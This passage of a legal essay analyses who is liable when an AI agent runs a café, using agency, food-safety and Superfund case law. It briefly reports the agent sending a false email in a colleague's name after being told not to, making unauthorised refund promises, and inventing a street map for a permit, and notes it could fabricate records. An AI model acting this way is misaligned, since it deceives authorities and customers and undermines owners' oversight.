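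Another of Ramakrishnan's objections does apply to owners. He describes a user who shows signs of being suicidal to one of a developer's models and a week later gets dangerous information from another, which has no access to the earlier conversation. If liability depends on whether a model was negligent, the developer is less likely to be liable than if it had used a single model. Similarly, a café could have one AI agent that takes bookings and has access to the terms, and another that answers complaints but doesn't. If the second makes a promise that contradicts the terms but is reasonable given the information it has, neither agent has been negligent, but the café has misled its customer. This example supports Ramakrishnan's conclusion that courts should look at the company's conduct rather than the model's.

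### Selecting and supervising an AI agent

Under section 7.05 of the Restatement, a principal is also liable for harm that results from its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising a legal agent. Since Mona is not a legal agent, a court would have to adapt this rule or use ordinary negligence, and it would ask much the same questions either way. A careful owner would have given Mona the terms, tested it on a few angry customers before opening, and perhaps had a person approve any message that promised money. An owner who had read about the unpaid refunds in the vending-machine simulation would struggle to argue that Mona's promise was unforeseeable.

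The effectiveness of this supervision is disputed. Principals normally control human agents by paying them for good results, monitoring them and imposing sanctions when things go wrong. Kolt argues that these methods might not work on AI agents, because nobody can interpret their decisions and they act at unprecedented speed and scale. Mona's second false email partly supports his argument. Most employees who had been told not to write to the authorities in a colleague's name would not then have done so in another colleague's name. Bonuses and threats of dismissal also do not mean the same to Mona as they would to a barista.

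His point about speed matters much more to an airline than to a café, which sends few enough emails for one person to read them all. If Air Canada had made an employee approve each of its chatbot's answers, it would have lost the savings the chatbot was meant to provide.

Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are more hopeful in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025). They argue that the way one piece of software interacts with another makes it possible to discipline AI agents, perhaps more reliably than rules discipline people. An employer can only tell a manager not to spend more than $500 without permission, but the owner of an AI agent can set up the payment system to refuse any such payment. This is a good answer to Kolt where the AI agent has to use a tool that the owner controls. Desai and Riedl also reject legal personhood for AI agents and hold humans responsible for what the agents do.

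A payment limit works less well against unwanted promises. Andon Labs could prevent Mona from paying a refund, but Mona could still promise one, and the promise could bind the café as soon as the customer accepted it. The limit might even make matters worse, because the customer would have a binding promise and no money. To prevent such promises, the owner has to have a person or another program check Mona's messages before they are sent. A program would be cheaper, but it would also make mistakes.

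### Contractors and the owner who stays away

Section 7.07 applies only to employees, which it defines as legal agents whose principal controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of their work. An independent contractor, such as the haulier in the grease case, chooses its own methods and so falls outside the rule.

An owner's argument that its AI agent is a contractor should fail, even if the owner leaves the methods to the agent, as Andon Labs did with Mona. Andon Labs can rewrite Mona's instructions whenever it likes, and under section 7.07 the right to control the work is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. The usual rule also protects a contractor's client because the injured person can sue the separate business that did the work, and Mona is not a separate business. A California statute, AB 316, goes further and bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused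 the harm autonomously.

The contractor argument is much stronger when the owner buys the whole service from another company. Suppose the florist also sells sandwiches and has signed up for Pion, and Andon Labs decides how the AI agent runs her shop. Andon Labs is a real business with a bank account, so it can be a contractor. If its AI agent draws up a careless preparation schedule and a customer falls ill, she can argue that she hired a specialist and left it to do its job. The customer then has a claim against Andon Labs but not against her, unless she chose Andon Labs carelessly or the duty was one that stays with her.

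The result would be different for the false refund promise, because contractors can bind the people they act for. A lawyer with authority to settle a case binds her client when she settles it, although the client has no say in how she does her work. Section 7.08 of the Restatement also makes a principal liable for torts that a legal agent commits through statements made with apparent authority, whether or not the legal agent is an employee. If Pion answers the florist's email, its promise of a refund is likely to bind her, however little control she has over Pion. She therefore gains nothing by ignoring what it tells her customers and can save money by checking.

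For the sandwich, by contrast, checking could lose her the contractor defence. If she corrects the preparation schedule every morning, the customer's lawyer can argue that she controlled the manner and means of the work and should be liable as an employer would be. If she misses a mistake, the customer can also accuse her of supervising badly. Her safest course is to choose a well-known vendor, record why she chose it, sign a contract that leaves the methods to the vendor, and then avoid directing the work herself. Companies that use freelance drivers and couriers have long had a similar reason to avoid giving them direct orders.

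The rule on negligent supervision, by contrast, gives the florist a reason to check on the AI agent, but a weak one. The customer has to prove that a reasonable florist would have checked, and a florist who bought the service because she knows nothing about running a kitchen could plausibly argue otherwise. Andon Labs cannot avoid liability this way in its own café, where no contractor stands between it and the customer, so every mistake it catches early is one it does not have to pay for. A court could give the florist the same incentive by treating her power to instruct the AI agent or switch it off as control, whether or not she used it.

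## Food law: company heads convicted without personal fault

The customer who ate the contaminated sandwich can sue for damages, mainly under product liability law. The authorities can also prosecute the sale. In a prosecution it hardly matters whether Mona resembles a tool, an employee or a contractor, because food law puts the duty on whoever runs the business. American courts can go further and convict the head of the company personally, even one who never saw the food and did not know anything was wrong with it.

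### Dotterweich and Park

The American rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). The Buffalo Pharmacal Company bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. Some shipments were mislabelled or adulterated (roughly, impure or contaminated). Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Joseph Dotterweich, under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. An appeals court overturned his conviction, holding that the Act applied to the company and not to its president. The Supreme Court restored it by five votes to four.

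Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through people, so everyone with "a responsible share" in the unlawful shipment commits the offence. If the law punished only companies, he wrote, those in an illicit trade would treat the fines as a licence fee. He admitted that the rule could be hard on someone who had no idea that anything was wrong, but said Congress had preferred to place the risk on people who could at least find out about the goods, rather than on customers who could not protect themselves. He declined to say which employees had a responsible share, leaving that to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries.

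Thirty years later, the president of a much larger company was convicted under the same Act. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents nesting among bales of flour in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse and found similar conditions, including mouse droppings in the room where meat hung and beside bales of lime Jello, one of which had been gnawed through. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. By March the warehouse was cleaner, but inspectors still found food contaminated by rodents.

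Acme pleaded guilty to all five counts, but Park went to trial. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". After the January letter, he had spoken to the company's vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already investigating and would correct the problems. Park said he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. Under cross-examination, he agreed that largely the same people handled sanitation in both cities, that the system "wasn't working perfectly" and that he was responsible for any result in the company. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

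An appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury might have convicted Park merely for being president. It required proof of some "wrongful action" of his own, such as gross negligence. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3. Under Chief Justice Warren Burger's test, the government must show that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. A job title alone is not enough, but the government does not have to prove that he knew about the violation. Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

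The Philadelphia letter was the most damaging evidence against Park's defence. Burger treated it as evidence that Park knew, before the inspectors went to Baltimore, that he could not rely on his system of delegation. The case therefore offers less guidance on a president who delegates sensibly and receives no warning. Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented, thought the majority had in effect adopted a negligence standard. He agreed with that standard but objected that the trial judge had not explained it to the jurors. He wrote that telling them to convict if Park had a "responsible relation" to the situation was like telling them to convict him if they found him guilty.

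### Prison sentences for egg producers

Neither Dotterweich nor Park went to prison. The modern case in which company heads did receive prison terms is *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), decided by the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006, tests of the hens and barns sometimes found salmonella, and they did so more and more often until the autumn of 2010. Before July 2010, the company tested its eggs only once, after an outbreak at a restaurant it supplied, and it held none back from sale. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that contaminated eggs made about 56,000 people ill in 2010.

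FDA inspectors found live and dead rodents in the laying areas, and manure piled to the rafters of one building. Quality Egg had written plans for preventing salmonella, but the barns had almost no records of anyone carrying them out. The company had never done the flock testing described in its food safety plan. Its employees had also falsified records and bribed an inspector.

The DeCosters pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, which carries up to a year in prison under this Act. The government accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. They appealed, arguing that the constitution did not allow prison for wrongs they had not personally committed.

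The appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one, but both judges in the majority relied on negligence. Judge Diana Murphy wrote that an officer is liable for his own failure to prevent the violation, so his liability is not vicarious. The DeCosters knew or should have known about the risks and did too little about them. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result only because the DeCosters had been negligent. He read Park to require negligence before a court can convict an officer of a violation that subordinates committed.

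Judge Arlen Beam dissented. He argued that no valid precedent supported prison without some measure of a guilty mind, and dismissed a 1943 ruling that had upheld a three-month sentence for another company president over adulterated eggs. He wrote that salmonella was hard to keep out of any large egg farm and that no rule had required the company to test its eggs before July 2010. These are good reasons for a lighter sentence, but they do not really rebut the finding of negligence, since a producer whose barns keep testing positive has reason to test the eggs even if he does not know that a particular egg is bad.

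The doctrine clearly allows conviction without knowledge, but it is less certain that it allows conviction without any fault, because Burger said that a responsible relationship implied "some measure of blameworthiness".

### The AI agent as a dependable subordinate

If the café were in the United States, the federal Act could cover the sandwich's ingredients, because it applies to food that a business holds for sale after the food has crossed state lines. A federal prosecution over one sick customer would still be unlikely. Marler's *The Park Doctrine Resurrected* describes the doctrine as seldom used and gives the example of the Jensens, who were prosecuted as individuals over contaminated cantaloupes that killed more than 30 people. A chain whose AI agent followed the same faulty sandwich schedule in 200 cafés would be a more likely target.

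The head of Andon Labs could then raise Park's defence, with Mona in place of the vice-presidents. It would probably be weaker, because Mona has no career or liberty to lose. Park's subordinates had their own reasons to keep the warehouses clean, including the risk of prosecution, since Burger made clear that more than one person in a company could be convicted under the doctrine. If software replaces the middle managers, fewer people have authority over the kitchen, and those who remain are mostly at the top of the company.

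The head of Andon Labs might also have had a warning like the Philadelphia letter, because sandwiches had already gone bad on the cold plate before anyone bought them. If someone told the head about this and the plate stayed in use, the head would be in much the same position as Park. Andon Labs could hardly claim that it had no reason to expect a failure, since its business is looking for failures in AI agents.

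The owner of an AI agent could have a better defence than Park in one respect. Andon Labs could test Mona on a thousand simulated mornings before relying on it, which Park could not have done with his vice-president. If Mona had always thrown the old sandwiches away in those tests, relying on it would look reasonable, and under Gruender's reading the head of the company should be acquitted. Under a literal reading of Burger's test, the head might still be convicted for having had the power to buy a proper fridge.

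His company's size was a better excuse for Park than it would be for the owner of an AI-run chain. Burger was willing to assume that no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, but he replied that Park could still have prevented basic failings in 16 warehouses. If the same AI agent ran 874 cafés, one new instruction to discard sandwiches after a few hours could apply to all of them the same day, so the owner would have more control over food safety than Park had.

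The baristas are also at some risk. Gruender noted that his court had applied strict liability to a defendant who personally took part in a violation. The barista personally sold the sandwich, whereas the head of the company did not. In theory, the prosecution could therefore have less to prove against a barista who followed Mona's schedule than against the person who put Mona in charge. Frankfurter would have trusted prosecutors not to charge the barista, and they probably would not.

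### Powerless to prevent the violation

Burger accepted that the Act does not require the impossible. An officer can claim that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. He must produce some evidence, and the government must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had that power.

Few owners of AI agents could make this claim successfully. It might work if the ham arrived with contamination that no ordinary check would reveal, but it might then work for a café with a human manager too. A harder case is an update by the developer that changes Mona's behaviour overnight, because the owner did not choose the update and perhaps could not have refused it. Even so, the owner could have fitted a fridge alarm that did not depend on Mona, or given someone else responsibility for food safety. The argument that nobody can predict what an AI model will do concerns the owner's foresight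 rather than their power to prevent the offence, and an owner who accepts it has more reason to install the alarm.

Giving away the power to prevent a violation should not help an owner either. Under Park, people in authority must put measures in place to prevent violations. If the florist's contract with Pion, Andon Labs' platform for running businesses, prevents her from changing the kitchen instructions, a court could well find that she failed in this duty when she signed it. She could also still have taken the sandwiches off the counter.

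Ignorance does not count as powerlessness either, because Frankfurter justified the rule by the officer's opportunity to find out. Staying away from the kitchen may protect the florist from the customer's claim, but not from prosecution. What she learns by checking can be used against her, as the Philadelphia letter was against Park, and an intent to defraud or mislead raises the maximum sentence under the Act from one year to three. But the letter counted against Park because the same system failed again afterwards. An owner who checks the cold plate and replaces it has much less to fear.

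### The European food business operator

European Union law places the duty first on the business rather than on its president. Article 17 of Regulation 178/2002 requires food business operators to ensure and verify that food in the businesses under their control complies with food law. *General Food Law*, on the UK government's legislation site, shows that the United Kingdom kept this requirement after leaving the EU.

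The Regulation defines an operator as a natural or legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company. Mona obtained the café's food permit but is neither, so the operator is Andon Labs. *Guidance on the Implementation of Articles 11, 12, 14, 17, 18, 19* (Standing Committee on the Food Chain and Animal Health, 2010) explains that the operator has primary responsibility because it is best placed to design a safe system. The guidance, which is not binding, adds that member states may not release operators from this duty. On that view, Sweden could not pass a law moving the whole duty from cafés to the developers of their AI agents.

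Article 14 forbids businesses from placing unsafe food on the market, which includes holding it for sale. The café therefore breaks the rule once the sandwich on the cold plate is no longer fit to eat, even if nobody buys it. If the sandwich was part of a batch, the law presumes that the rest of the batch is unsafe too, unless a detailed assessment finds no evidence of this.

Teknoscienze's *Food crisis and the crucial role of science*, a trade column, calls the operator's obligation to verify "absolute". That word fits the duty better than the punishment, because the committee's guidance says that liability depends on national law and the specific rule broken. Each member state sets its own penalties, which must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and one state may require proof of fault where another does not. The guidance also recommends judging each business in the supply chain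 by whether it did its own part properly, which sounds more like negligence than absolute liability. Andon Labs could therefore have breached EU law over the sandwich without committing a crime.

### Written plans and the people behind them

EU law also sets out how operators must try to prevent such cases. Under *Regulation (EC) No 852/2004 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), a food business must have permanent procedures based on hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). The business identifies what could make the food dangerous and the steps at which it can control the danger. It sets a limit for each of those steps, monitors whether the limit is met, and decides in advance what to do if it isn't. It must also check regularly that the procedures work and keep records in proportion to its size.

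For the sandwich, the hazard is bacteria growing in the filling and the critical step is storage. The café might set a maximum storage temperature and time, measure both, and throw away anything over either limit. An AI agent could do most of this well, since the work is mostly reading numbers and following a rule.

The operator must also review the procedure whenever it changes the product, the process or any step. Buying a cold plate instead of a fridge is such a change. If Mona bought the plate and nobody reviewed the procedure, the café broke the rule the day it started using the plate, even if nobody fell ill. It is less clear whether replacing Gemini with GPT-5.5 counts as a change in the process. It probably should if the model decides when to throw food away, because a new model may decide differently.

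The Regulation does not explicitly forbid Mona to write the plan, but it requires the operator to ensure that "those responsible" for developing and maintaining the procedure have had adequate training in HACCP. The drafters surely had people in mind, and an AI model that has processed a lot of text about food safety has not had training in their sense. A 2021 amendment requires commitment from management, which includes verifying that checks happen on time and that staff are suitably supervised. None of these requirements rules out automation, and the Regulation itself mentions automatic devices for checking temperature and pressure during heat treatment of sealed food.

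American rules for food factories, in part 117 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, are more explicit about the human role. A "preventive controls qualified individual", someone with specific training or equivalent experience, must prepare the food safety plan or oversee its preparation, and must carry out or oversee the review of monitoring records. An AI agent could draft the plan, but a qualified human would have to oversee the work. These requirements would apply to a factory that made sandwiches for shops but not to Mona's kitchen, because they generally do not cover restaurants and cafés.

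The American rule requires oversight directly, whereas under Park the owner must work out from the threat of prosecution how much oversight is needed. The American rule's weakness is that a qualified person might approve whatever the AI agent has written without reading it properly. The Quality Egg plans show that a document is of little use if nobody acts on it.

### Proving due diligence

Under section 21 of Britain's *Food Safety Act 1990*, a defendant has a due diligence defence if it proves that it "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to avoid an offence by itself or by anyone under its control. It only has to show that this is more likely than not. The UK Food Standards Agency's guide *The Food Safety Act 1990* (2009) says that the defence also applies to the separate offence of placing unsafe food on the market, which is the offence that best fits the sandwich.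 Courts may expect less of a small business than of a major retailer, which would help the florist more than a company that develops AI agents.

Delegating the work to an AI agent is not enough for this defence. Choosing a good agent is one precaution, but the Act requires all reasonable ones, such as a cheap fridge alarm that alerts a human. Diligence also means making sure that the precautions work in practice, so a café is not diligent if the alarm goes off every night and nobody reacts.

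A defendant may blame somebody else, but must normally give the prosecutor written notice with whatever information it has about that person's identity. Naming Mona would be useless because Mona is not a person. The florist could name Andon Labs, but she would still have to show that she had taken reasonable precautions herself. For certain offences, the defence is easier to establish if the business neither prepared nor imported the food, but she cannot use this version if her own staff made the sandwiches. Section 20 of the *Food Safety Act 1990* also allows a court to convict another person whose act or default caused the offence, even if nobody prosecutes the shop.

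In practice the defence depends on records. The café would need its hazard plan, the temperature readings for that week, and a note of what someone did after each alarm. Because an AI agent was in charge, the café should also keep the instructions and model version in use at the time, and the results of any tests done before opening. A person should have compared some of the readings with a separate thermometer.

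Records written by Mona would be much less convincing. An AI model can produce a plausible list of temperatures without measuring anything, just as Mona drew a street it had never seen for its police permit. Readings should therefore go straight from the sensor to a file that Mona cannot edit. A court should also be suspicious of human records, given what Quality Egg's employees did, but a person who invents a reading knows it is false and may admit it under questioning.

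### Whether punishment without fault is fair

The main objection to all these rules, which Justice Frank Murphy raised in his dissent in Dotterweich, is that criminal punishment should depend on personal guilt. He accepted that a president might be liable to his company and its shareholders for mismanagement. But he thought courts should not impose the stigma of a criminal conviction on someone with no evil intention unless Congress had clearly said so.

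In 1948 the Senate voted to limit criminal liability under the Act to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but negotiators from the two chambers removed the amendment, as Burger pointed out in Park. The removal weakens the argument that the courts misread Congress, although it does not show that their rule is just.

Frankfurter replied that somebody has to bear the risk. A customer cannot inspect a warehouse or measure the temperature of a sandwich, while the head of the company can have someone do both. Burger added that people who run food businesses have chosen their positions. A more practical reply is that prosecutors could hardly enforce the law if they had to prove guilty knowledge. The Eighth Circuit took this argument from the 1943 egg case, another appeals court's ruling, which Beam rejected. The argument is especially strong for an AI-run café, where there may be no human who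 knew about the sandwich until the customer was in hospital.

These replies justify a $50 fine more easily than three months in prison. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a summary of its part in the case, accepts that the Supreme Court has allowed fines for responsible officers but argues that a strict liability offence should never lead to prison. One critic quoted in Sellers's *Execs' Prison Terms Spark Legal, Food Industry Debate* (2016) found it "scary" that a manager could go to prison for an employee's actions. But both judges in the majority found the DeCosters negligent, so the critic's concern applies more to what prosecutors might try next than to this ruling.

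The DeCosters' lawyers therefore attacked negligence as well, arguing in a petition for rehearing posted on the FDA Law Blog that someone can allege negligence whenever anything has gone wrong. This is a serious problem for owners of AI agents. After a customer falls ill, it will be easy to identify the instruction that would have prevented the illness, and much harder to remember the many others that seemed equally important beforehand. A judge can reduce the danger by asking what the owner knew at the time and reserving prison for people who ignored repeated warnings.

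Fining only the company would avoid most of the injustice. But if the café were a separate company without the assets to pay, fines would achieve little, because the owner could open another. Prosecuting the person in charge avoids this problem.

The due diligence defence is a better compromise, because an owner who took proper care can avoid conviction. But an owner who was careful and cannot prove it can still be convicted, and this is more likely when there is no human manager to call as a witness.

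## Environmental law: when a parent company answers for a polluting plant

When a company cannot pay, one option is to prosecute the person in charge. The more common approach in American environmental law is to seek the money from another company, because cleaning up a polluted site may cost far more than the business that ran it was ever worth. Courts have therefore had to decide when a parent company (one that owns another company, its subsidiary) must pay for its subsidiary's pollution. Their decisions matter to anyone who owns an AI-run café, because putting the café in a subsidiary takes little more than paperwork.

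### Who pays under Superfund

In 1980 Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), known as Superfund after the trust fund it created. Two years earlier, chemicals had seeped out of an industrial landfill at Love Canal in New York State, and hundreds of residents had to leave. Under CERCLA the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can clean up a contaminated site and recover the cost from the responsible parties, or make them do the work. Those parties include the site's present owners and operators, and whoever owned or operated it when the hazardous substances went into the ground. Companies that sent waste there and transporters that chose the site can also be liable.

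Courts have made this liability unusually broad, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025) explains. It is strict, so a company is liable even if it took precautions. It also covers waste dumped before the Act existed. It is "joint and several", so the government can collect the whole cost from any one responsible party. A company that sent a tenth of the barrels of waste might pay for all of them if the other companies have gone bankrupt. If some of the others are still in business, the company can sue them for a contribution, and a judge divides the cost in whatever way the judge considers fair.

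There are few defences. A party can escape liability if the pollution was caused solely by an act of God, an act of war, or a third party with whom it had no contractual relationship. To use the third-party defence, it must also show that it handled the substance with due care and took precautions against what the third party might foreseeably do.

Congress later added exemptions, including one that encourages oversight and one that discourages it. Someone who buys land knowing it may be contaminated is exempt only after having a professional investigate the site's history, and must then take reasonable steps to stop any leaks. A bank that holds the land as security for a loan is exempt only if it takes no part in managing the site.

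### The chemical plant near Muskegon

The leading case on parent companies is about a chemical plant that the Ott Chemical Company opened near Muskegon, Michigan, in 1957. In 1965 CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, acquired the business through a wholly owned subsidiary, also called Ott, which ran the plant until 1972. The next owner went bankrupt in 1977 and abandoned the site. Over those twenty years, waste water went into seepage lagoons and contaminated the soil and groundwater. The site also held 8,700 drums, as well as unprotected tanks of phosgene, a poisonous gas, according to the EPA's *NPL Site Narrative for Ott/Story/Cordova Chemical Co*.

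The federal and state governments sued CPC itself in 1989 because its subsidiary no longer existed. The trial judge held CPC liable as an operator because it had chosen the subsidiary's directors and filled its management with CPC officials, and another CPC official had helped to shape the subsidiary's environmental policy. An appeals court disagreed, holding that a parent was an operator only if it ran the plant in the subsidiary's place or as a joint venture with it. Otherwise the government had to "pierce the corporate veil", which means persuading a court to ignore the separation between a company and its shareholders, usually because they have used the company to commit fraud.

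The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected both approaches in *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998). It held that a parent is liable for its subsidiary's acts only if the corporate veil can be pierced, because nothing in CERCLA changes that basic rule of company law. But a parent can be liable for its own acts if it operated the plant, which means running or directing the plant's pollution-related work, such as disposing of hazardous waste or deciding how to comply with environmental rules. The Court said the trial judge should have looked at what CPC did at the plant instead of how far it controlled its subsidiary.

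The Court gave examples of how a parent might operate a plant. The parent might run it alone or in a joint venture. A director who sits on both companies' boards might run it for the parent's benefit, although courts presume that such a person is acting for the subsidiary when dealing with the subsidiary's business. Or the person managing the plant might be an agent of the parent alone, with "no hat to wear but the parent's hat". The Court thought this last example might describe G.R.D. Williams, who coordinated environmental affairs for CPC and held no position at the subsidiary. It sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether his role amounted to CPC operating the plant.

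In November 2001 the trial court decided that Williams had not. He had written memos demanding that the subsidiary get his approval for all environmental decisions, and had urged it to put off installing pollution controls. But Honigman's *Federal Court Holds Parent Corporation Not Liable At Ott-Story Site* explains that the subsidiary's managers mostly ignored him, and that the court concluded he had no real authority over them. *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) adds that he had advised the subsidiary not to tell regulators about an expensive treatment option, and that he never visited the plant.

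The public was left to pay most of a bill of about $90 million in Muskegon, although the Department of Justice's *Statement by Lois J. Schiffer* (1998) had welcomed the 1998 ruling, on the day it was issued, as confirmation that polluters should pay for their own messes. The pumps that treat the groundwater are still running, and Michigan has been responsible for them since 2011, according to Bridge Michigan.

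Williams's advice would have made the pollution worse, but it caused none because nobody followed it. It is more troubling that CPC owned every share in the business for seven years, yet the outcome depended on how much attention the managers paid to Williams's memos.

### Ownership, control and staying away

CERCLA therefore imposes two kinds of liability, which affect oversight differently. A company that owns a site is liable because it holds title, even if it never visits, so it might as well find out what happens there. An operator is liable because of what it controls, so a parent can avoid operator liability by leaving decisions about waste to its subsidiary.

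A company may avoid liability based on ownership too, by having a subsidiary buy the site, because the parent then owns shares in the subsidiary and the subsidiary owns the land. If the company owns the site itself, it cannot avoid liability by ignoring it.

Before 1998, a parent company's liability for a subsidiary's polluting plant depended on where the plant was. Some federal appeals courts held the parent liable if it was able to control the subsidiary, whether or not it did so, which worked much like liability by ownership. Others required actual control, such as involvement in the subsidiary's daily business, which gave parents an incentive to stay out. A legal commentary on Mondaq (2001) describes companies that stayed out for this reason and calls these "hardly the incentives the superfund law was designed to create".

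After *Bestfoods*, a parent can appoint the directors, approve the budget, monitor performance and set general policies without becoming an operator. Cannon and Michaels describe later cases in which a parent's staff inspected the subsidiary's premises, gave it legal advice or visited its mine frequently, and courts treated this as normal oversight. But the parent lost in the Kayser-Roth case, where one of its officers, who had no position at the subsidiary, played a central part in environmental compliance and decided that the subsidiary should use the chemical that later contaminated the site.

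A parent can thus monitor almost anything its subsidiary does, but has to be careful about giving orders. This is better than a rule that rewards ignorance, though it still discourages the parent from taking the most useful step, which is to overrule a subsidiary that is about to dump waste.

### What happened to emissions

The ruling changed the law in some parts of the United States and hardly at all in others, which created a natural experiment. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used it to test whether parents that are less likely to pay for a clean-up let their subsidiaries pollute more. The paper cites an average cost of $43 million for cleaning up a site on the EPA's priority list.

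The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American plants must report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release into the ground, air and water. The sample covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each. About half the observations came from regions where courts had used the ability-to-control or actual-control test, so parents there gained protection in 1998. The comparison group was the other half, from regions where courts had already required veil-piercing.

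Akey and Appel then measured how much more emissions changed in the first group than in the second. They compared plants that belonged to the same parent in the same year, and plants that used the same chemical, so a downturn at the parent or a new substitute for a chemical should not distort the result. They concentrated on releases into the ground, such as waste in landfills, because CERCLA clean-ups mostly deal with those.

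Over the five years after the ruling, ground emissions at the plants whose parent companies had gained protection rose by about 5 to 9% relative to the comparison group. Plants without a parent company, which the ruling should not have affected, showed no such rise. This is the most convincing check in the study, since a change in local attitudes or economic conditions would probably have affected those plants too.

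The working paper's explanation is that the parents spent less on preventing pollution. Plants became less likely to modify their equipment or production processes to reduce waste, by 15 to 17% according to the paper's introduction and 16 to 35% according to its results section. Cheaper measures, such as better record keeping and maintenance schedules, did not change, and neither output nor employment clearly rose. In Shavell's terms, the level of care fell and the level of activity stayed about the same.

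The increase came mainly from subsidiaries with poor credit scores. That makes sense, because a subsidiary that can pay for its own clean-up has to do so, whatever the rule for parents. The ruling also seems to have made subsidiaries financially weaker. The share with a high-risk credit score rose by about a percentage point, from an average of 4.3%.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Nearly 85% of the observations are zeros, because most plants release a given chemical only into the air or water. The study kept the zeros by using the logarithm of one plus the number of pounds, and on that scale going from nothing to ten pounds counts for more than going from 1,000 to 5,000. However, the increase was similar among plants that were already releasing chemicals into the ground in 1997, so the direction of the effect does not seem to depend on this choice. The results are also less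 certain because the plants report their own emissions and there were only eleven court regions to compare.

A bigger limitation here is that nobody measured oversight. Where courts had used the actual-control test, the ruling both lowered the parent's expected liability and made ordinary supervision legally safer. Emissions in those regions rose roughly as much as in the ability-to-control regions, whereas they should have fallen if fear of getting involved had been the main cause of pollution. This suggests that the money at stake mattered more to parents than the freedom to supervise, but there are too few regions in each group to be sure.

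A 2008 court ruling involving Apex Oil made it harder for companies to shed some clean-up duties in bankruptcy, which left their creditors with more to lose. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) reports that pollution then fell among the affected firms, apparently because their creditors pressured them.

### The grease in the lake

Suppose Mona's unlicensed haulier had emptied his load of grease into a storm drain in the United States. Ordinary cooking grease is probably not a hazardous substance under CERCLA, which applies to particular listed chemicals and wastes. But suppose he had also taken away some canisters of caustic oven cleaner. CERCLA exempts some parties that contributed less than 110 gallons of liquid to a site on the priority list, but not for waste they sent after March 2001.

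Such a claim against a food business would not be unusual. In *United States v. Ralston Purina Co* (1982), reported in the Environmental Law Reporter, a court entered judgment under CERCLA and two water pollution statutes against a soybean processor that had let an explosive solvent into the sewers of Louisville, Kentucky.

Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Liability*, CERCLA covers not only owners and operators but also any person who "by contract, agreement, or otherwise arranged for disposal" of its hazardous substances. Mona's contract with the haulier arranged for disposal, so Andon Labs may be liable even though it does not own the storm drain or the lake and did not operate them. Never looking at its AI agent's waste contracts may not protect an owner.

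Andon Labs might reply that nobody there knew about the contract. In *Burlington Northern* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a company arranges disposal only if it takes intentional steps to dispose of a substance. But the company in that case had sold a useful chemical, some of which leaked during delivery, whereas a contract to take waste away has no purpose except disposal. An owner that tells an AI agent to run a café surely means it to get rid of the rubbish, and the owner does not have to intend the rubbish to end up in a lake to count as having arranged its disposal.

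The third-party defence would fail as well, because the haulier was working under a contract with the café. Hiring an independent contractor often protects the client in agency law, but here the contract makes the client liable, however carefully somebody chose the contractor. Andon Labs cannot improve its position by not reading the contract, and reading it might have prevented the dumping.

The answer changes if the pollution is at the café itself, for example if a barista follows Mona's cleaning instructions and pours the oven cleaner onto the ground behind the kitchen. The landlord is liable as the owner of the site. Andon Labs runs the café and is probably liable as the operator. It could object that an operator has to manage or direct something and that none of its people did. But Mona is not a person, so if its decisions did not count as the company's, a busy café would have no operator.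 If Andon Labs had bought the building, it would be both owner and operator.

### Penalties under the Clean Water Act

The grease alone is more likely to create liability under the Clean Water Act, which prohibits anyone from discharging a pollutant from a pipe, truck or similar source into protected waters without a permit. Restaurant waste easily counts as a pollutant. Civil liability is strict, so careful oversight is no defence. The statute sets a maximum penalty of $25,000 a day for each violation, which inflation adjustments have raised to more than $60,000. In choosing the amount, a judge considers how serious the violation was, how much money it saved, and whether the defendant made a good-faith effort to comply, so careful oversight can make the penalty much smaller.

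The haulier is the obvious defendant because he emptied the tank, but courts have also held people liable who were responsible for the work or controlled how it was done. An owner that left the route and destination to the haulier has a fair argument that it falls into neither group, though the argument is weaker if the owner discussed them with him. Staying out of the contractor's decisions may therefore help an owner under this Act in a way that it does not under CERCLA.

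The criminal provisions expressly include "any responsible corporate officer", so judges did not have to create the rule as they did in food law. But prosecutors have to prove at least negligence. For a first offence, a negligent violation carries up to a year in prison and a knowing violation up to three years.

A supervisor can be convicted for negligence even when a contractor's worker causes the spill. Edward Hanousek supervised a rock-quarrying project for a railway in Alaska. In 1994, while he was off duty, a contractor's backhoe operator hit an unprotected oil pipeline, and oil ran into the Skagway River. Hanousek was sentenced to six months in prison for failing to have the pipeline protected. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1999, holding that ordinary carelessness was enough.

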